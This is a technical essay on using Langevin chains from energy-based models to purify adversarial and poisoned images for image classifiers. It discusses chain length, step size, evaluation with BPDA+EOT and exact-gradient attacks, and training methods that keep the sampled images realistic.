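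Mitchell's comparison uses images from settled chains, but a purification chain stops much sooner. Broad directions take longer to respond to the new noise level, so a slightly higher η might do less damage within 1,500 steps. It would also help little. In a bowl, η doesn't affect how fast the offset shrinks, and raising it to 1.1 only widens the scatter that hides the remaining offset by 10%. But the same change divides the height of every energy barrier by 1.21. For a barrier of h = 8, the Eyring-Kramers law then predicts about four times as many crossings, which makes the class much easier to lose.

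### Sensitivity to the starting image

Mitchell also reports the maximal Lyapunov exponent, a measure of how strongly a small change to the starting image affects the rest of the chain. Run two chains from almost identical images with exactly the same noise, and let d(k) be the distance between them after k steps. The exponent is

λ = lim (1/k) ln(d(k)/d(0)),

as k grows without bound, for an infinitesimally small initial gap in the direction that grows fastest or shrinks slowest. The gap changes by a factor of about e^λ per step. Chains converge if λ is negative and separate exponentially if it is positive, which is the usual sign of chaos.

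In a bowl, λ is about −τ²/(2σ²), where σ is the spread along the broadest direction. For σ = 1 and τ = 0.01, this is −0.00005 per step, which would be hard to tell from zero. The measured exponent was zero at low η and became positive just below η = 1, so the defense operates slightly inside the chaotic range.

*Stochastic Security* presents chaos as a second explanation of how sampling erases adversarial signals, besides the chain's gradual loss of memory. If small differences grow unpredictably, an attacker can't easily work out how changing a pixel will affect the result 1,500 steps later. At λ = 0.01, a tiny difference would grow by a factor of about three million over the chain. The gradient of the output with respect to the input would grow similarly and vary greatly from run to run, so an average over a few runs would be of little use to the attacker.

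Such sensitivity can make an attack harder to compute even if the perturbation survives. A process that doubles every pixel value at each step has a positive exponent λ, yet anyone can recover the starting image exactly by halving the values. A Langevin chain in a narrow bowl has a negative exponent and removes the perturbation almost completely. With pure noise, the gap between the two chains never changes, so λ is zero, but the starting image still slowly becomes harder to identify. This is because the exponent compares chains that share the same noise, whereas the defense draws new noise for every run. Whether a perturbation survives depends on how much the possible results from the clean and attacked images overlap.

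The exponent also describes only infinitesimal gaps between paths, but an adversarial perturbation is finite. *Synchronization, Lyapunov exponents and stable manifolds for random dynamical systems* (Scheutzow and Vorkastner, 2017) constructs a one-dimensional random system with a positive exponent whose paths still merge. The same system run backwards in time has a negative exponent, but every path that starts away from zero goes to infinity.

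A positive exponent is unexpected for Langevin sampling. *Synchronization by noise* (Flandoli, Gess and Scheutzow, 2014) proves that continuous-time chains with shared noise eventually merge in a broad class of smooth energies, including ones with several low points. According to *Noise dependent synchronization of a degenerate SDE* (2016), a positive exponent rules out such merging in its double-well system. The 2014 theorem doesn't cover the chains in *Stochastic Security*, which take finite steps on an energy with sharp kinks. Either feature might produce the measured growth, so the exponent may reflect the implementation more than the landscape of natural images.

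The kinks also affect what an attacker can learn from gradients. They come from LeakyReLU, a function used inside the network that consists of two straight lines meeting at zero. Between kinks the slope of the energy is constant and its second derivatives are zero. A Langevin step multiplies an infinitesimal change in the image by

I − (τ²/2)H,

where I is the identity matrix and H is the matrix of second derivatives of U. With H = 0, the change passes through all 1,500 steps unaltered. Du and colleagues point out that exact gradients then give the same attack as BPDA, which treats the purifier as the identity. The attacker gets no information about how the energy bends over larger distances, even though this bending is what moves the image.

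To obtain useful gradients, Du and colleagues retrained the EBM with a smooth version of LeakyReLU. At a budget of 8/255, BPDA+EOT left this model with 49.8% robust accuracy, similar to the 53.5% they measured for the original. An attack using exact gradients reduced the retrained model's accuracy to 6.08%. Averaging the gradient over only 20 chains at each attack step was enough to find effective perturbations despite the randomness of individual chains.

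This is strong evidence against relying on chaos for protection, although Du and colleagues didn't report the Lyapunov exponent of the retrained model, which may be less chaotic than the original. It also weakens the simpler argument that randomness protects the purifier, because an attacker needs only the average effect of a perturbation, which EOT estimates. Srinivasan and colleagues made a version of that argument, proposing that an attacker can't aim accurately at a purifier whose outputs scatter widely, and Mitchell likewise writes that the added noise makes the purifier difficult to target.

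The original LeakyReLU model may look strong for the same reason as the defenses that Athalye and colleagues broke, since its exact gradients contain no information about the purifier. Du and colleagues leave attacks on models with kinks like LeakyReLU's to future work. One could test this by computing the gradients on a smoothed copy of the original network and then trying the resulting images on the original defense.

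## Choosing the number of steps

After fixing the model and the step size, the defender has to choose the number of steps K. The defender can't calculate K from the window between relaxation and crossing, because both times are unknown for a real image model. Hill and colleagues chose K by experiment.

### The sweep on CIFAR-10

Hill and colleagues ran their defense with chains of up to 5,000 steps and measured natural and robust accuracy at each length on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images. They used the BPDA+EOT attack with a budget of 8/255. To save time, they averaged each attack gradient over 7 chains instead of the 15 used in their main experiments, which made the attack slightly weaker.

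Chains of up to 100 steps gave almost no robustness. With longer chains, robust accuracy rose gradually and levelled off at around 2,000 steps. At 1,500 steps it was about 55% or slightly higher, judging by the 54.9% that the stronger attack later gave on the full test set. Natural accuracy fell from about 95% without a chain to about 84% at 1,500 steps.

Hill and colleagues chose 1,500 steps as a compromise between robustness, natural accuracy and computation. The computation is proportional to the number of steps, and testing the defense takes much more of it than using the defense does. The main attack takes 50 gradient steps with 15 chains each, so attacking one image requires 50 × 15 × 1,500, or about 1.1 million, Langevin steps. One evaluation of the 10,000 test images took about two and a half days on four graphics cards, and the team ran the attack from five random starting points.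 Chains of 2,000 steps would have taken a third longer for little extra robustness.

The sweep locates the plateau only roughly. With 1,000 images, an accuracy of 55% has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so small differences between neighbouring values of K may be due to chance.

The relaxation formula helps explain the slow start and the gradual rise. The next table gives the ideal observer's success at other chain lengths, again with τ = 0.01 and the whole perturbation in one direction of spread σ.

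| Steps | Correct guesses, σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 500 | 76% | 99.7% | nearly 100% |
| 1,500 | 50% | 75% | 92% |
| 2,000 | 50% | 64% | 84% |
| 5,000 | 50% | 50% | 57% |

After 100 steps, the observer still makes almost no mistakes, even in the narrowest of these directions. A real perturbation has components in many directions, and these fade at different speeds, so robustness should rise gradually.

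The formula doesn't explain why the rise ends near 2,000 steps, when broad directions would still hold clear traces of the perturbation. The chain may be losing the class of some images while it cleans others. Hill and colleagues count an image as robust only if the defense also labels its clean version correctly, so robust accuracy can never exceed natural accuracy. The attacker may also have already pushed the remaining images into the wrong basin, where more steps don't help.

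### Where the accuracy goes

For the full CIFAR-10 test set, Hill and colleagues report these accuracies with their own EBM and classifier:

| Chain | Clean images | Classifier-only attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.3% | 0% | – |
| 10 steps | 95.9% | 0.01% | – |
| 1,500 steps | 84.1% | 78.9% | 54.9% |

Ten steps do no harm, but they rescue only one attacked image in 10,000, even though the attacker has ignored the purifier.

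At 1,500 steps, the classifier still labels about 55 of 100 test images correctly under a perturbation designed to account for the purifier. The classifier alone gets about 5 wrong. Running the chain on clean images adds 11 errors, a perturbation designed without regard to the purifier adds 5 more, and designing it to account for the purifier adds another 24.

The 11-point drop in accuracy can't come from a surviving perturbation, because the clean images had none. It is also a net figure, since the chain may correct some of the 4.7% of images that the classifier alone gets wrong. The share of images that the classifier gets right alone but wrong after the chain is therefore between 11.2% and 15.9%.

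Some of these images may still show their original class. The chain may turn a cat into a dog, or it may leave a recognizable cat whose blurred or altered details mislead a classifier trained on sharp photographs. Hill and colleagues suggest that keeping the image's appearance more stable could help considerably where classification depends on precise details. A defender could separate the two cases by training a second classifier on purified images with their original labels. Any accuracy this classifier recovers reflects class information that the chain kept but the original classifier couldn't use. The remaining errors may reflect lost class information, although the failures of a single classifier can't prove that.

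The next 5 points do depend on the perturbation, since the chain, the classifier and the original photographs are the same as before. Part of the perturbation may survive the chain and mislead the classifier, or the perturbation may have pushed the starting image into the wrong basin.

The same ambiguity applies to the 24 points lost to the adaptive attack, but the attack's design suggests that surviving perturbations account for most of them. BPDA computes changes that would fool the classifier if the chain left them in place. It doesn't use the locations of the ridges between basins, so it can push an image over one only by accident. No one has tested this explanation directly. One test would be to show the purified images to people. If they still see a cat in an image when the classifier labels it a dog, the perturbation has survived. A second classifier would be a weaker test, because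 perturbations designed for one classifier often fool others too.

Some of the 24 points may also be due to chance. The attacker produces a new candidate image at each of the 50 attack steps, from each of five starting points, and only one has to succeed. If the defense scores the correct label and a wrong one almost equally, its random noise can eventually produce the wrong label. When Hill and colleagues extended the attack to 1,000 steps, most successes still came within the first 50, and they thought this randomness probably caused some of the later ones.

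### Finer classes

If the chain moves between similar images, it should do more damage when the classes are similar. Hill and colleagues also tested the defense on the house numbers of SVHN and the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. They compared it there with standard adversarial training, not with an undefended classifier, so the drop in accuracy that the chain causes on clean images can be calculated only for CIFAR-10. In the next table, "kept" is robust accuracy divided by natural accuracy.

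| Data set | Purification: natural | Robust | Kept | Adversarial training: natural | Robust | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 92.2% | 67.6% | 73% | 89.6% | 50.4% | 56% |
| CIFAR-10 | 84.1% | 54.9% | 65% | 87.3% | 45.8% | 52% |
| CIFAR-100 | 51.7% | 26.1% | 51% | 59.6% | 25.5% | 43% |

On clean images, purification is about 3 points more accurate than adversarial training on SVHN, 3 points less accurate on CIFAR-10 and 8 points less accurate on CIFAR-100. Both methods have to separate CIFAR-100's finer classes, so the widening gap suggests that the chain itself does more harm when classes are similar. This evidence is weak because adversarial training also lowers accuracy on clean images, by an amount that may differ between data sets, and because purification's accuracy differs by 8 points between SVHN and CIFAR-10 although both have ten classes.

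Under attack, both defenses keep a smaller share of their accuracy on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10. The drop is 14 percentage points for purification and about 10 for adversarial training, so most of purification's drop seems to come from the harder task. The comparison of robust accuracy also favours purification, because an attacker can compute exact gradients for an adversarially trained classifier, while BPDA only approximates the purifier's.

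A more direct test is to score the same purified images by CIFAR-100's 20 broader groups of classes, such as trees and large carnivores. This would restore much of the lost accuracy if the chain mostly turns maples into oaks, but little if it turns them into bicycles. The comparison should include the original images, because the classifier also confuses maples with oaks without a purifier.

CIFAR-100 might do better with a chain shorter than 1,500 steps, because less drift is enough to change an image's label. The low natural accuracy was measured at only that length, and testing other lengths on CIFAR-100 could find a better balance.

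### Two hundred steps on ImageNet

In *EBM Life Cycle*, Hill and colleagues used a much shorter chain of 200 Langevin steps for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They used images of 224 by 224 pixels and an attack budget of 2/255. After varying K, they judged 200 a reasonable choice for both natural accuracy and robustness, which were 68% and 42% in the main evaluation.

This is far below the 1,000 to 3,000 steps that the same paper gives as the range for adversarial defense, and only twice the number that gave almost no protection on CIFAR-10. The attacker's smaller budget may explain the difference, but that budget applies to each pixel value, and an ImageNet image of this size has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image. If the attacker changes every value by the full budget, the perturbation has a length of about 3.04 in image space, compared with 1.74 on CIFAR-10.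 The ImageNet perturbation would therefore be harder to hide for a noise-only chain with the same τ.

But distances between photographs also grow with the number of pixels. Relative to those distances, the ImageNet perturbation is about a quarter as large, so it should be less able to push an image into another class. A larger fraction of a small perturbation may also have to survive purification to change an ordinary classifier's prediction. The two experiments differ in the EBM, the classifier and the number of classes as well as the budget, so they don't show which difference allowed the shorter chain.

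Computation time probably mattered too, since each step takes longer for a large image. Model instability is a less likely reason for stopping at 200, because the team designed the training for chains of about 2,000 steps. A value of K chosen for one data set and budget is only a starting point for another.

With the same data set and K, a different model can give a different balance between natural and robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10, 1,500 steps with the midrun EBM from the 2022 paper gave 79% natural accuracy, 5 points lower than with the 2020 model, and 56.7% robust accuracy, 2 points higher.

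### How far to trust the robust figures

The natural accuracies are fairly reliable, but the robust accuracies hold only for the attack that produced them. Du and colleagues roughly reproduced the published BPDA+EOT result on 510 CIFAR-10 images. But when they attacked the retrained smooth model with exact gradients, its robust accuracy was only 6% (31 of 510 images), although its natural accuracy was about 85%. Lucky noise probably doesn't explain the drop, because they saved only the final image of each attack and then evaluated it with 50 fresh chains. Later tables don't independently support the original figures. For example, *Test-Time Adversarial Defense with Opposite Adversarial Path and High Attack Time Cost* (Yeh, Yu and Lu, 2025) lists the 2020 paper's 84.12%, 78.91% and 54.90% and marks them as copied. The true robust accuracy of the original, non-smooth EBM is still unknown, and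 54.9% may be far too high. The shape of the sweep is also uncertain. BPDA's approximation becomes less accurate as the chain gets longer, so part of the rise between 100 and 2,000 steps may come from a weaker attack rather than a stronger defense.

### Choosing K for a new model

A defender with a new EBM should repeat the sweep rather than adopt 1,500 steps. Crum and colleagues used 1,500 steps for five EBMs trained with 50 to 200 Langevin steps per update, and the models with longer training chains defended better against both kinds of attack. A weak result at K = 1,500 can therefore be due to the model as well as the chain length, and a sweep over K alone can't correct a poorly trained model.

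The defender should choose K on separate images from those used to report the final accuracy. Hill and colleagues chose K on 1,000 test images and then reported results for the whole test set, which includes them. This probably introduced little bias, because they were choosing only one setting and accuracy varied fairly little with K, but a validation set would avoid the problem. The defender should also use the same images at every K, which makes differences between chain lengths easier to detect. With separate samples of 1,000 images, even a 4-point gap at accuracies near 55% could easily be due to chance.

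#### Clean images

To measure natural accuracy across the sweep, the defender only needs to run the longest chain. A chain of 5,000 steps passes through every shorter length, so the defender can apply the classifier after 10, 100, 500, 1,500 steps and so on.

The same run can track class changes in individual chains. For each image the classifier labels correctly at the start, the defender records every chain's label at each checkpoint. The share of chains with a wrong label is a more sensitive warning than natural accuracy. With Du and colleagues' retrained EBM, natural accuracy was 76% with one chain and about 85% with 50.

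It also helps to record which labels replace the original ones and whether they last. If a chain switches from "cat" to "dog" and stays there, it has probably reached another basin. If the label flickers between the two, this suggests that the image is near the classifier's boundary and may have lost some detail. If many chains end in the same class whatever their starting class, the model may be drifting towards one type of unrealistic image. Looking at a sample of the images would help to confirm these interpretations.

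#### Attacked images

The defender has to compute a new attack for each number of steps K. An image optimized against a 1,500-step chain is not necessarily the most harmful input for a 500-step chain, so reusing it could make the shorter chain look safer than it is. Du and colleagues reuse saved attacked images when they vary the number of chains in the defense, but they keep the length of each chain fixed. Rescoring a saved image takes 27 seconds, while computing a new attack takes 13 minutes per image.

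The sweep should include K = 0, the classifier without a purifier. An ordinary classifier's robust accuracy is near zero at this baseline, but a classifier that already has some robustness can become less robust when a defense is added. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) gives an example with SODEF, another defense that works at test time. The original evaluation computed gradients indirectly, with the adjoint method. With direct gradients, SODEF's robust accuracy was 49.28%, below the 53.69% of the underlying classifier alone.

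BPDA+EOT is useful for a first pass over many chain lengths, but the final choice requires exact gradients. In Du and colleagues' tests, storing every step to compute an exact gradient exhausted the graphics card's memory beyond 150 steps. Their recalculation method keeps memory use constant but roughly doubles the time. At 13 minutes per image for 1,500 steps, exact attacks on 100 images at 500, 1,000, 1,500, 2,000 and 3,000 steps would take nearly five days on comparable hardware. With 100 images, the margin of error is about ten percentage points when robust accuracy is near 50%. This sample is large enough to distinguish a defense with 50% robust accuracy from one with 6%, but too small to choose between 1,500 and 2,000 steps.

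This test is not very informative unless the purifier has a smooth activation function. At each K, the defender should also check that a stronger attack doesn't change the result. In *EBM Life Cycle*, Hill and colleagues did this for ImageNet by raising the number of attack steps from 50 to 200 and using more chains per gradient. Robust accuracy on 1,600 images was 38%, about 4 points lower than in the main evaluation. They describe the results as consistent, but an error of that size could matter when neighbouring values of K give similar accuracy.

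#### Weighing the two accuracies

The best K also depends on how often attacks occur. Suppose a share q of the inputs is attacked, and let N(K) and R(K) be natural and robust accuracy after K steps. The overall accuracy is

A(K) = (1 − q)N(K) + qR(K).

More steps are worthwhile as long as the gain in R, multiplied by q, exceeds the loss in N, multiplied by 1 − q. For the CIFAR-10 defense, going from no chain to 1,500 steps costs 11.2 points on clean images and gains 54.9 points under the adaptive attack. The defense therefore improves overall accuracy if q is greater than

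11.2 / (11.2 + 54.9) ≈ 17%.

If every attacker ignores the purifier, the gain is 78.9 points and the threshold falls to about 12%. With the retrained model and exact gradients, the chain lowers accuracy on clean inputs by 10.6 points and raises it on attacked inputs by only 6.1, so more than 63% of inputs would have to be attacked before purification improved overall accuracy. This calculation treats all errors as equally harmful. A defender who considers a successful attack much worse than an ordinary mistake would accept a longer chain at a lower rate of attack, provided that robust accuracy does rise with K.

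## Training a model whose images stay realistic for the whole chain

A chain can also lose the image's class without entering another class's basin. If the EBM is badly calibrated, long chains drift towards unrecognizable images with extreme colours. This drift, called oversaturation, limits how long the chain can run even when the classes are well separated. Whether it starts within 1,500 steps depends mainly on the EBM's training.

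### Why short training chains cause the drift

Training adjusts the network's weights θ in many small updates. Each update compares a batch of photographs with a batch of images from Langevin chains, and moves the weights against the gradient

(average of ∇θU over the photographs) − (average of ∇θU over the chain images).

Each training update lowers the energy of the photographs and raises the energy of the chain images. In theory, the chain images should be random draws from the model's current distribution. Running chains long enough for that at every update would be far too slow, so developers typically stop them after about 100 steps.

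Training therefore never raises the energy of images that its chains don't reach. Suppose some garish images each have an energy 20 lower than a photograph's. Under the model, each is e^20, or nearly 500 million, times as likely as a photograph, and a chain that reaches them will probably stay. If chains from realistic images take 5,000 steps on average to reach them, with exponentially distributed times, only 2% of 100-step training chains will do so, compared with 26% of 1,500-step purification chains.

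The usual check on training, the difference in average energy between photographs and chain images, doesn't reveal this problem. Nijkamp and colleagues found that the difference came close to zero after only a few updates, whether or not the chains had settled. The updates tend to strengthen the energy gradient when photographs have the lower energy, so that the next chains descend further, and to weaken it when the chain images have the lower energy. Training can thus settle into a balance in which the chains match the photographs' energy just when they stop, while a longer chain keeps descending. In all the earlier models of this type that the team examined, chains much longer than the training chains ended at unrealistic images with much lower energy than photographs.

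A high likelihood doesn't rule out oversaturation either. Suppose a model gives 1% of its probability to a perfect copy of the distribution of photographs and 99% to garish images. The log-probability of a photograph is only ln 100 ≈ 4.6 lower than under the perfect copy alone, or 0.0015 per pixel value in a CIFAR-10 image. Yet a fully mixed chain would spend 99% of its time among the garish images. In *EBM Life Cycle*, Hill and colleagues make this kind of argument and show that the problem extends beyond EBMs. Their Langevin chains of 100,000 steps on GLOW, a generative model whose likelihood can be computed exactly, also ended at unrealistic images.

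### Unstable models as purifiers

To measure the effect on the defense, Hill and colleagues trained an unstable EBM for *Stochastic Security*. It had the same network and training settings as their stable one, except for the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. They varied the number of Langevin steps for both models under the same BPDA+EOT attack. The stable model reached a useful balance at about 1,500 steps, but the unstable one had no good chain length. Short chains left the perturbation in place, and longer ones oversaturated the images, so natural accuracy fell and robust accuracy stayed low.

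They also measured how realistic the images remained, using the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). This measure passes two sets of images through a pretrained image-recognition network, which turns each image into a list of features. If the features have means μ₁ and μ₂ and covariance matrices Σ₁ and Σ₂, then

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½),

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A lower value means that the two sets look more alike to the network. For chains started from training photographs, the FID of the unstable model rose quickly as oversaturated images appeared, while that of the stable model stayed fairly low. FID can't show whether each image kept its class. If a chain turned every frog into a realistic truck and every truck into a realistic frog, the FID would barely change.

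The two earlier EBM defenses also produced oversaturated images in long chains. The next table gives their accuracy, in percent, under a classifier-only attack at 8/255. The 1,500-step figures for the earlier models come from 1,000 images.

| Model | No chain: clean | Attacked | 10 steps: clean | Attacked | 1,500 steps: clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and Mordatch | 47.1 | 32.2 | 48.9 | 36.7 | 48.7 | 37.5 |
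| Grathwohl and colleagues | 92.8 | 9.3 | 90.9 | 12.6 | 75.5 | 23.8 |
| Hill and colleagues | 95.3 | 0.0 | 95.9 | 0.01 | 84.1 | 78.9 |

With the joint model of Grathwohl and colleagues, 1,500 Langevin steps lowered accuracy on clean images by 17 points and raised it on attacked images by less than 15. Oversaturation can explain the loss on clean images, but probably not the whole result. After the chain, the classifier still labelled 75.5% of clean images correctly, so most of them remained recognizable, but it labelled only 23.8% of attacked images correctly.

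The joint design may have contributed. The energy comes from the class scores, so an attack that raises the score of a wrong class can also make the image more likely under the purifier. The chain then has little tendency to undo the change. No one has tested this explanation. The comparison between the stable and unstable models is better evidence about oversaturation, because only the optimizer differed.

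Du and Mordatch had computed their attacks through the whole chain, as had Grathwohl and colleagues. This should in theory make an attack stronger. Hill and colleagues found that the simpler classifier-only attack did at least as much damage, and suggested that the chain's complicated gradients had weakened the original attacks. They didn't run BPDA+EOT on these models because sampling from such large networks was too slow.

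### Holding the chain close to the input

Du and Mordatch let each pixel value move by at most 0.03. This limit keeps the image recognizable under any model, but it also restricts how much of the perturbation the chain can remove.

If an attacker raises a pixel value v by the full budget of 8/255, or about 0.0314, the chain starts at v + 0.0314 and can reach only values between v + 0.0014 and v + 0.0614. It can't return to v, however many steps it runs. A chain from the clean image can reach values between v − 0.03 and v + 0.03, so the two ranges overlap by slightly less than half. If the chains spread each value evenly over its range, about half of the 3,072 values in a purified attacked image would lie outside the range that a chain from the clean image can reach. An observer who knew the clean image could almost always tell which image the chain started from.

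A wider limit would let the chain undo more of the perturbation but would also allow more oversaturation. In the table, the Du and Mordatch model's accuracy changes by less than one point between 10 and 1,500 steps, on both clean and attacked images, as expected if the chain quickly reaches its limit.

### Switching from Adam to slow SGD

To remove the limit, Hill and colleagues needed a model whose long chains stayed realistic. Nijkamp and colleagues had already trained such models, but the training took a lot of computation. Starting each training chain from static required about 20,000 steps per update. They reduced this to 500 by keeping a bank of 10,000 images. Each update took 100 images from the bank, continued their chains, and put the results back, so the chain behind each stored image grew very long over many updates.

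This works only if the weights change slowly. Many versions of the model have updated each stored image, so the image resembles the result of a long chain run on the current version only if those versions were nearly the same. Nijkamp and colleagues found that Adam, an optimizer that adjusts the size of each weight's changes according to the recent size of its gradients, seemed to prevent realistic long chains. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) worked if the learning rate, which sets the size of each change, was low enough.

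Adam is much better than SGD at producing realistic images from short chains, so the 2021 method uses both optimizers. Adam runs for the first 50,000 updates at a learning rate of 0.0001. The short chains soon give realistic images, while the long ones remain badly oversaturated. SGD then runs for 100,000 updates at a learning rate of 0.00005. The short chains hardly change, and the long ones gradually become realistic. Each update needs only 100 Langevin steps, and Hill and colleagues put the total computation at 20% of the earlier method's.

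The bank in this method holds as many images as the training set (50,000 for CIFAR-10). If each update draws 100 of them, every stored image takes part in about 200 updates during the slow phase and goes through about 20,000 Langevin steps. This is far more than in a purification chain, even though no single update runs more than 100 steps.

### Training only for the length of the defense

The bank method becomes harder to use with more varied data. A bank of fixed size can't represent the variety of ImageNet, and images that stay in the bank too long get stuck in one basin and develop defects. Replacing some stored images with fresh ones could help, but fresh images have been through few Langevin steps, so if they are replaced often, training no longer corrects the model's behaviour in very long chains.

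In *EBM Life Cycle*, Hill and colleagues accept this limitation, because a defender who stops after 1,500 steps doesn't need to know where the chain would be after 100,000. The model may contain garish images of very low energy as long as chains rarely reach them before they stop. The team's midrun training method works as follows:

1. Fill a bank with images from a pretrained generator, a network that turns random numbers into realistic images. The bank holds 20,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet.
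2. Draw a batch of photographs and a batch of stored images, and run 100 Langevin steps from each stored image.
3. Update the weights to lower the energy of the photographs and raise the energy of the chain images.
4. Replace each chain image with a fresh one from the generator with probability p, and otherwise return it to the bank.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for 150,000 updates, lowering the learning rate in stages.

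The replacement probability is

p = K_train / K_defense = 100 / 2,000 = 0.05,

where K_train is the number of steps per update and K_defense is the chain length for which the model should stay stable. On average, an image goes through 1/p = 20 rounds of 100 steps before replacement, or 2,000 steps in total.

Chain lengths vary widely around this average. The probability that an image goes through more than n rounds is 0.95^n. About 46% of the chain images used for updates have therefore been through more than 1,500 steps, but only 0.6% have been through more than 10,000. As a result, training regularly corrects drift that occurs within the length of the defense but almost never corrects drift that occurs much later. Hill and colleagues report that fresh photographs also work as replacements, so the generator isn't essential. The replacements do need to look realistic, because a chain that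 starts from static first has to move to the region of natural images.

The learning rate falls from 0.0001 to 0.00001 after 50,000 updates, then by another factor of ten every 25,000 updates until it reaches 0.00000001. If each update draws 100 images from the bank of 20,000, a stored image comes up about once every 200 updates, so its 20 rounds span about 4,000 updates. The weights must barely change over that time for the rounds to act as one chain.

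Hill and colleagues tested this by training a CIFAR-10 model the same way but without lowering the learning rate. Its images were no longer realistic after 1,500 steps, so replacement alone isn't enough. The midrun method also uses Adam throughout, which suggests that Adam caused problems in the earlier experiments because it changed the weights too fast late in training, and that a low enough learning rate prevents this.

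To keep images stable over very long chains, the same paper also holds fresh images in a separate bank until they have gone through 50,000 to 75,000 steps, and only then uses them to update the model. Even so, some images were visibly oversaturated after a million steps.

### What midrun training gained and cost

The midrun model's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 56.7%, only 1.8 points above the 2021 model's. The 56.7% figure comes from 5,000 images, so its margin of error is about 1.4 points, and the attacks on the two models used different numbers of chains per gradient.

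The 5-point drop in clean accuracy, from 84% to 79%, is clearer and matters more for most uses. If both robust accuracies are correct, the midrun model has better overall accuracy only when more than about three quarters of inputs are attacked.

The paper doesn't isolate the cause of the lower natural accuracy. The midrun model has a different network as well as a different training method. Its settings are also unclear, because the main text gives a replacement probability of 0.05 and a defense of 1,500 steps, while the list of settings for CIFAR-10 gives 0.025 and 2,000 steps. If the defense did run for 2,000 steps, the extra length could account for part of both the higher robust accuracy and the lower natural accuracy, because longer chains had the same effects in the 2021 model.

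ImageNet provides the stronger case for midrun training, since no one had made an EBM defense work there before. On 10,000 validation images, the defense had 68.4% natural accuracy and 41.8% robust accuracy at 2/255. With that many images, the fall to 38% under the heavier attack is more than chance would explain. Two adversarially trained classifiers in the paper's comparison had natural accuracies of 61% and 64% and robust accuracies of about 43%. The best adversarially trained classifier did much better, with 82.2% on clean images and 58.6% under attack at 4/255, twice the perturbation budget.

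The ImageNet defense ran for only 200 steps, but its step size was τ = 0.02 instead of the 0.01 used for CIFAR-10. Its running time was therefore 200 × 0.02²/2 = 0.04, the same as 800 steps at the CIFAR-10 step size, so the two defenses differ much less in running time than in number of steps. The replacement probability was still 0.05, which means the team trained for stability over 2,000 steps, ten times as many as the defense used. Their formula gives p = 0.5 for a 200-step defense, but it isn't known whether this would have improved accuracy.

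### Longer chains during training

A developer can also bring stored images closer to samples of the current model by running more Langevin steps per update. Crum and colleagues tested this with their five EBMs. In the 2025 revision of their paper, the models used 50, 75, 100, 150 and 200 steps per update, and each trained for 250,000 updates, switching from Adam to SGD halfway.

The models with longer training chains defended better with the same 1,500-step purification. The team ran BPDA+EOT only at 8/255, and otherwise used the classifier-only attack with 1,000 images at each budget. Accuracy before the attack also rose, so part of the improvement came from damaging clean images less.

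The experiment supports the claim that more sampling during training gives a better purifier, but it doesn't show that the improvement comes from longer training chains. The number of updates was fixed and the team never replaced stored images, so the 200-step model also received four times as much total sampling as the 50-step model. More updates with shorter chains and a lower learning rate might have worked just as well. The team trained only one model at each length, so differences between training runs could also have affected the trend.

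The extrapolations by Crum and colleagues are much weaker. They fitted a linear trend to the five models and extended it to the point where purification would fully restore the classifier's accuracy on clean images. The predicted training length doesn't rise steadily with the strength of the attack. It is 450 steps per update for a budget of 2/255, 247 for 5/255, 655 for 7/255 and 419 for 11/255. A stronger attack should not be easier to undo, so these differences probably reflect noise in the fits.

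The relationship is also unlikely to be linear. Even with a perfect model, a 1,500-step chain adds fresh noise and replaces details, so some class information may be lost however long the training chains are. Yet for unperturbed images, the linear trend predicts full accuracy after 1,500 Langevin steps if the model is trained with 338 steps per update, while the 2021 model lost 11 points. Training a few models with 300 to 700 steps per update would test the prediction directly. The team estimates that a 450-step model would take about 3.25 days to train on one graphics card.

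### Cleaning a poisoned training set

Langevin chains can also protect a classifier against data poisoning, in which the attacker alters images in its training set. Typically the attacker changes about 1% of the images by at most 8/255 and leaves their labels correct. In the Narcissus attack, the altered images carry a faint pattern, and a classifier trained on them gives the attacker's chosen label to test images with the same pattern.

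In *PureEBM*, Pooladzandi, Jiang and colleagues (2024) ran every training image through one Langevin chain of 150 steps and trained an ordinary classifier on the results. Under the Narcissus attack, the share of patterned CIFAR-10 test images given the attacker's label fell from 44% to 1.3%, while natural accuracy fell from 94.9% to 92.9%. They call chains of this length "mid-run", although *EBM Life Cycle* uses the term for chains of about 1,000 steps or more.

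They chose 150 steps by running a small search over settings, with one poisoning scenario for each way of training the classifier, and by measuring distances between images. The purified image was closest to the clean original after about 150 steps. At about 150 to 200 steps, it became closer to the clean original than to the poisoned version.

This crossing point has a simple meaning. Let x be the clean image, δ the perturbation and y the purified image. Then y is closer to x than to x + δ exactly when

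(y − x) · δ < ‖δ‖² / 2,

so when less than half of the perturbation remains along its own direction. At the crossing point, the chain has therefore removed only about half of it. This may be enough to stop a classifier from learning a rare pattern, but it would be a poor standard for a defense against attacks on individual test images.

A more direct guide is the effect of the chain length on the trained classifier. Pooladzandi and colleagues measured this for Narcissus with a classifier designed for very fast training:

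| Steps | Average attack success | Success for the worst class | Natural accuracy | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.4% | 95.7% | 94.0% | 7 s |
| 25 | 10.6% | 84.6% | 92.8% | 55 s |
| 50 | 2.2% | 3.7% | 92.4% | 93 s |
| 100 | 1.9% | 3.5% | 91.9% | 169 s |
| 150 | 1.9% | 4.1% | 91.5% | 245 s |
| 300 | 1.7% | 2.9% | 90.6% | 478 s |

At 25 steps, the attack still works for at least one class, though this isn't visible in the average. By 50 steps the defense is nearly complete, and further steps mainly lower accuracy and add time. For this attack and classifier, 50 steps would have been a better choice than 150.

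These chains can be much shorter than the 1,500 steps of the test-time defense, partly because the attacker prepared the altered images without accounting for the purifier. The classifier also trains on purified images, so it can adapt to their distortions, and the test images don't pass through the chain. If a few training images change class, they act like a few wrong labels, which a classifier can usually tolerate. The 2-point loss in accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how often a 150-step chain changes an image's class.

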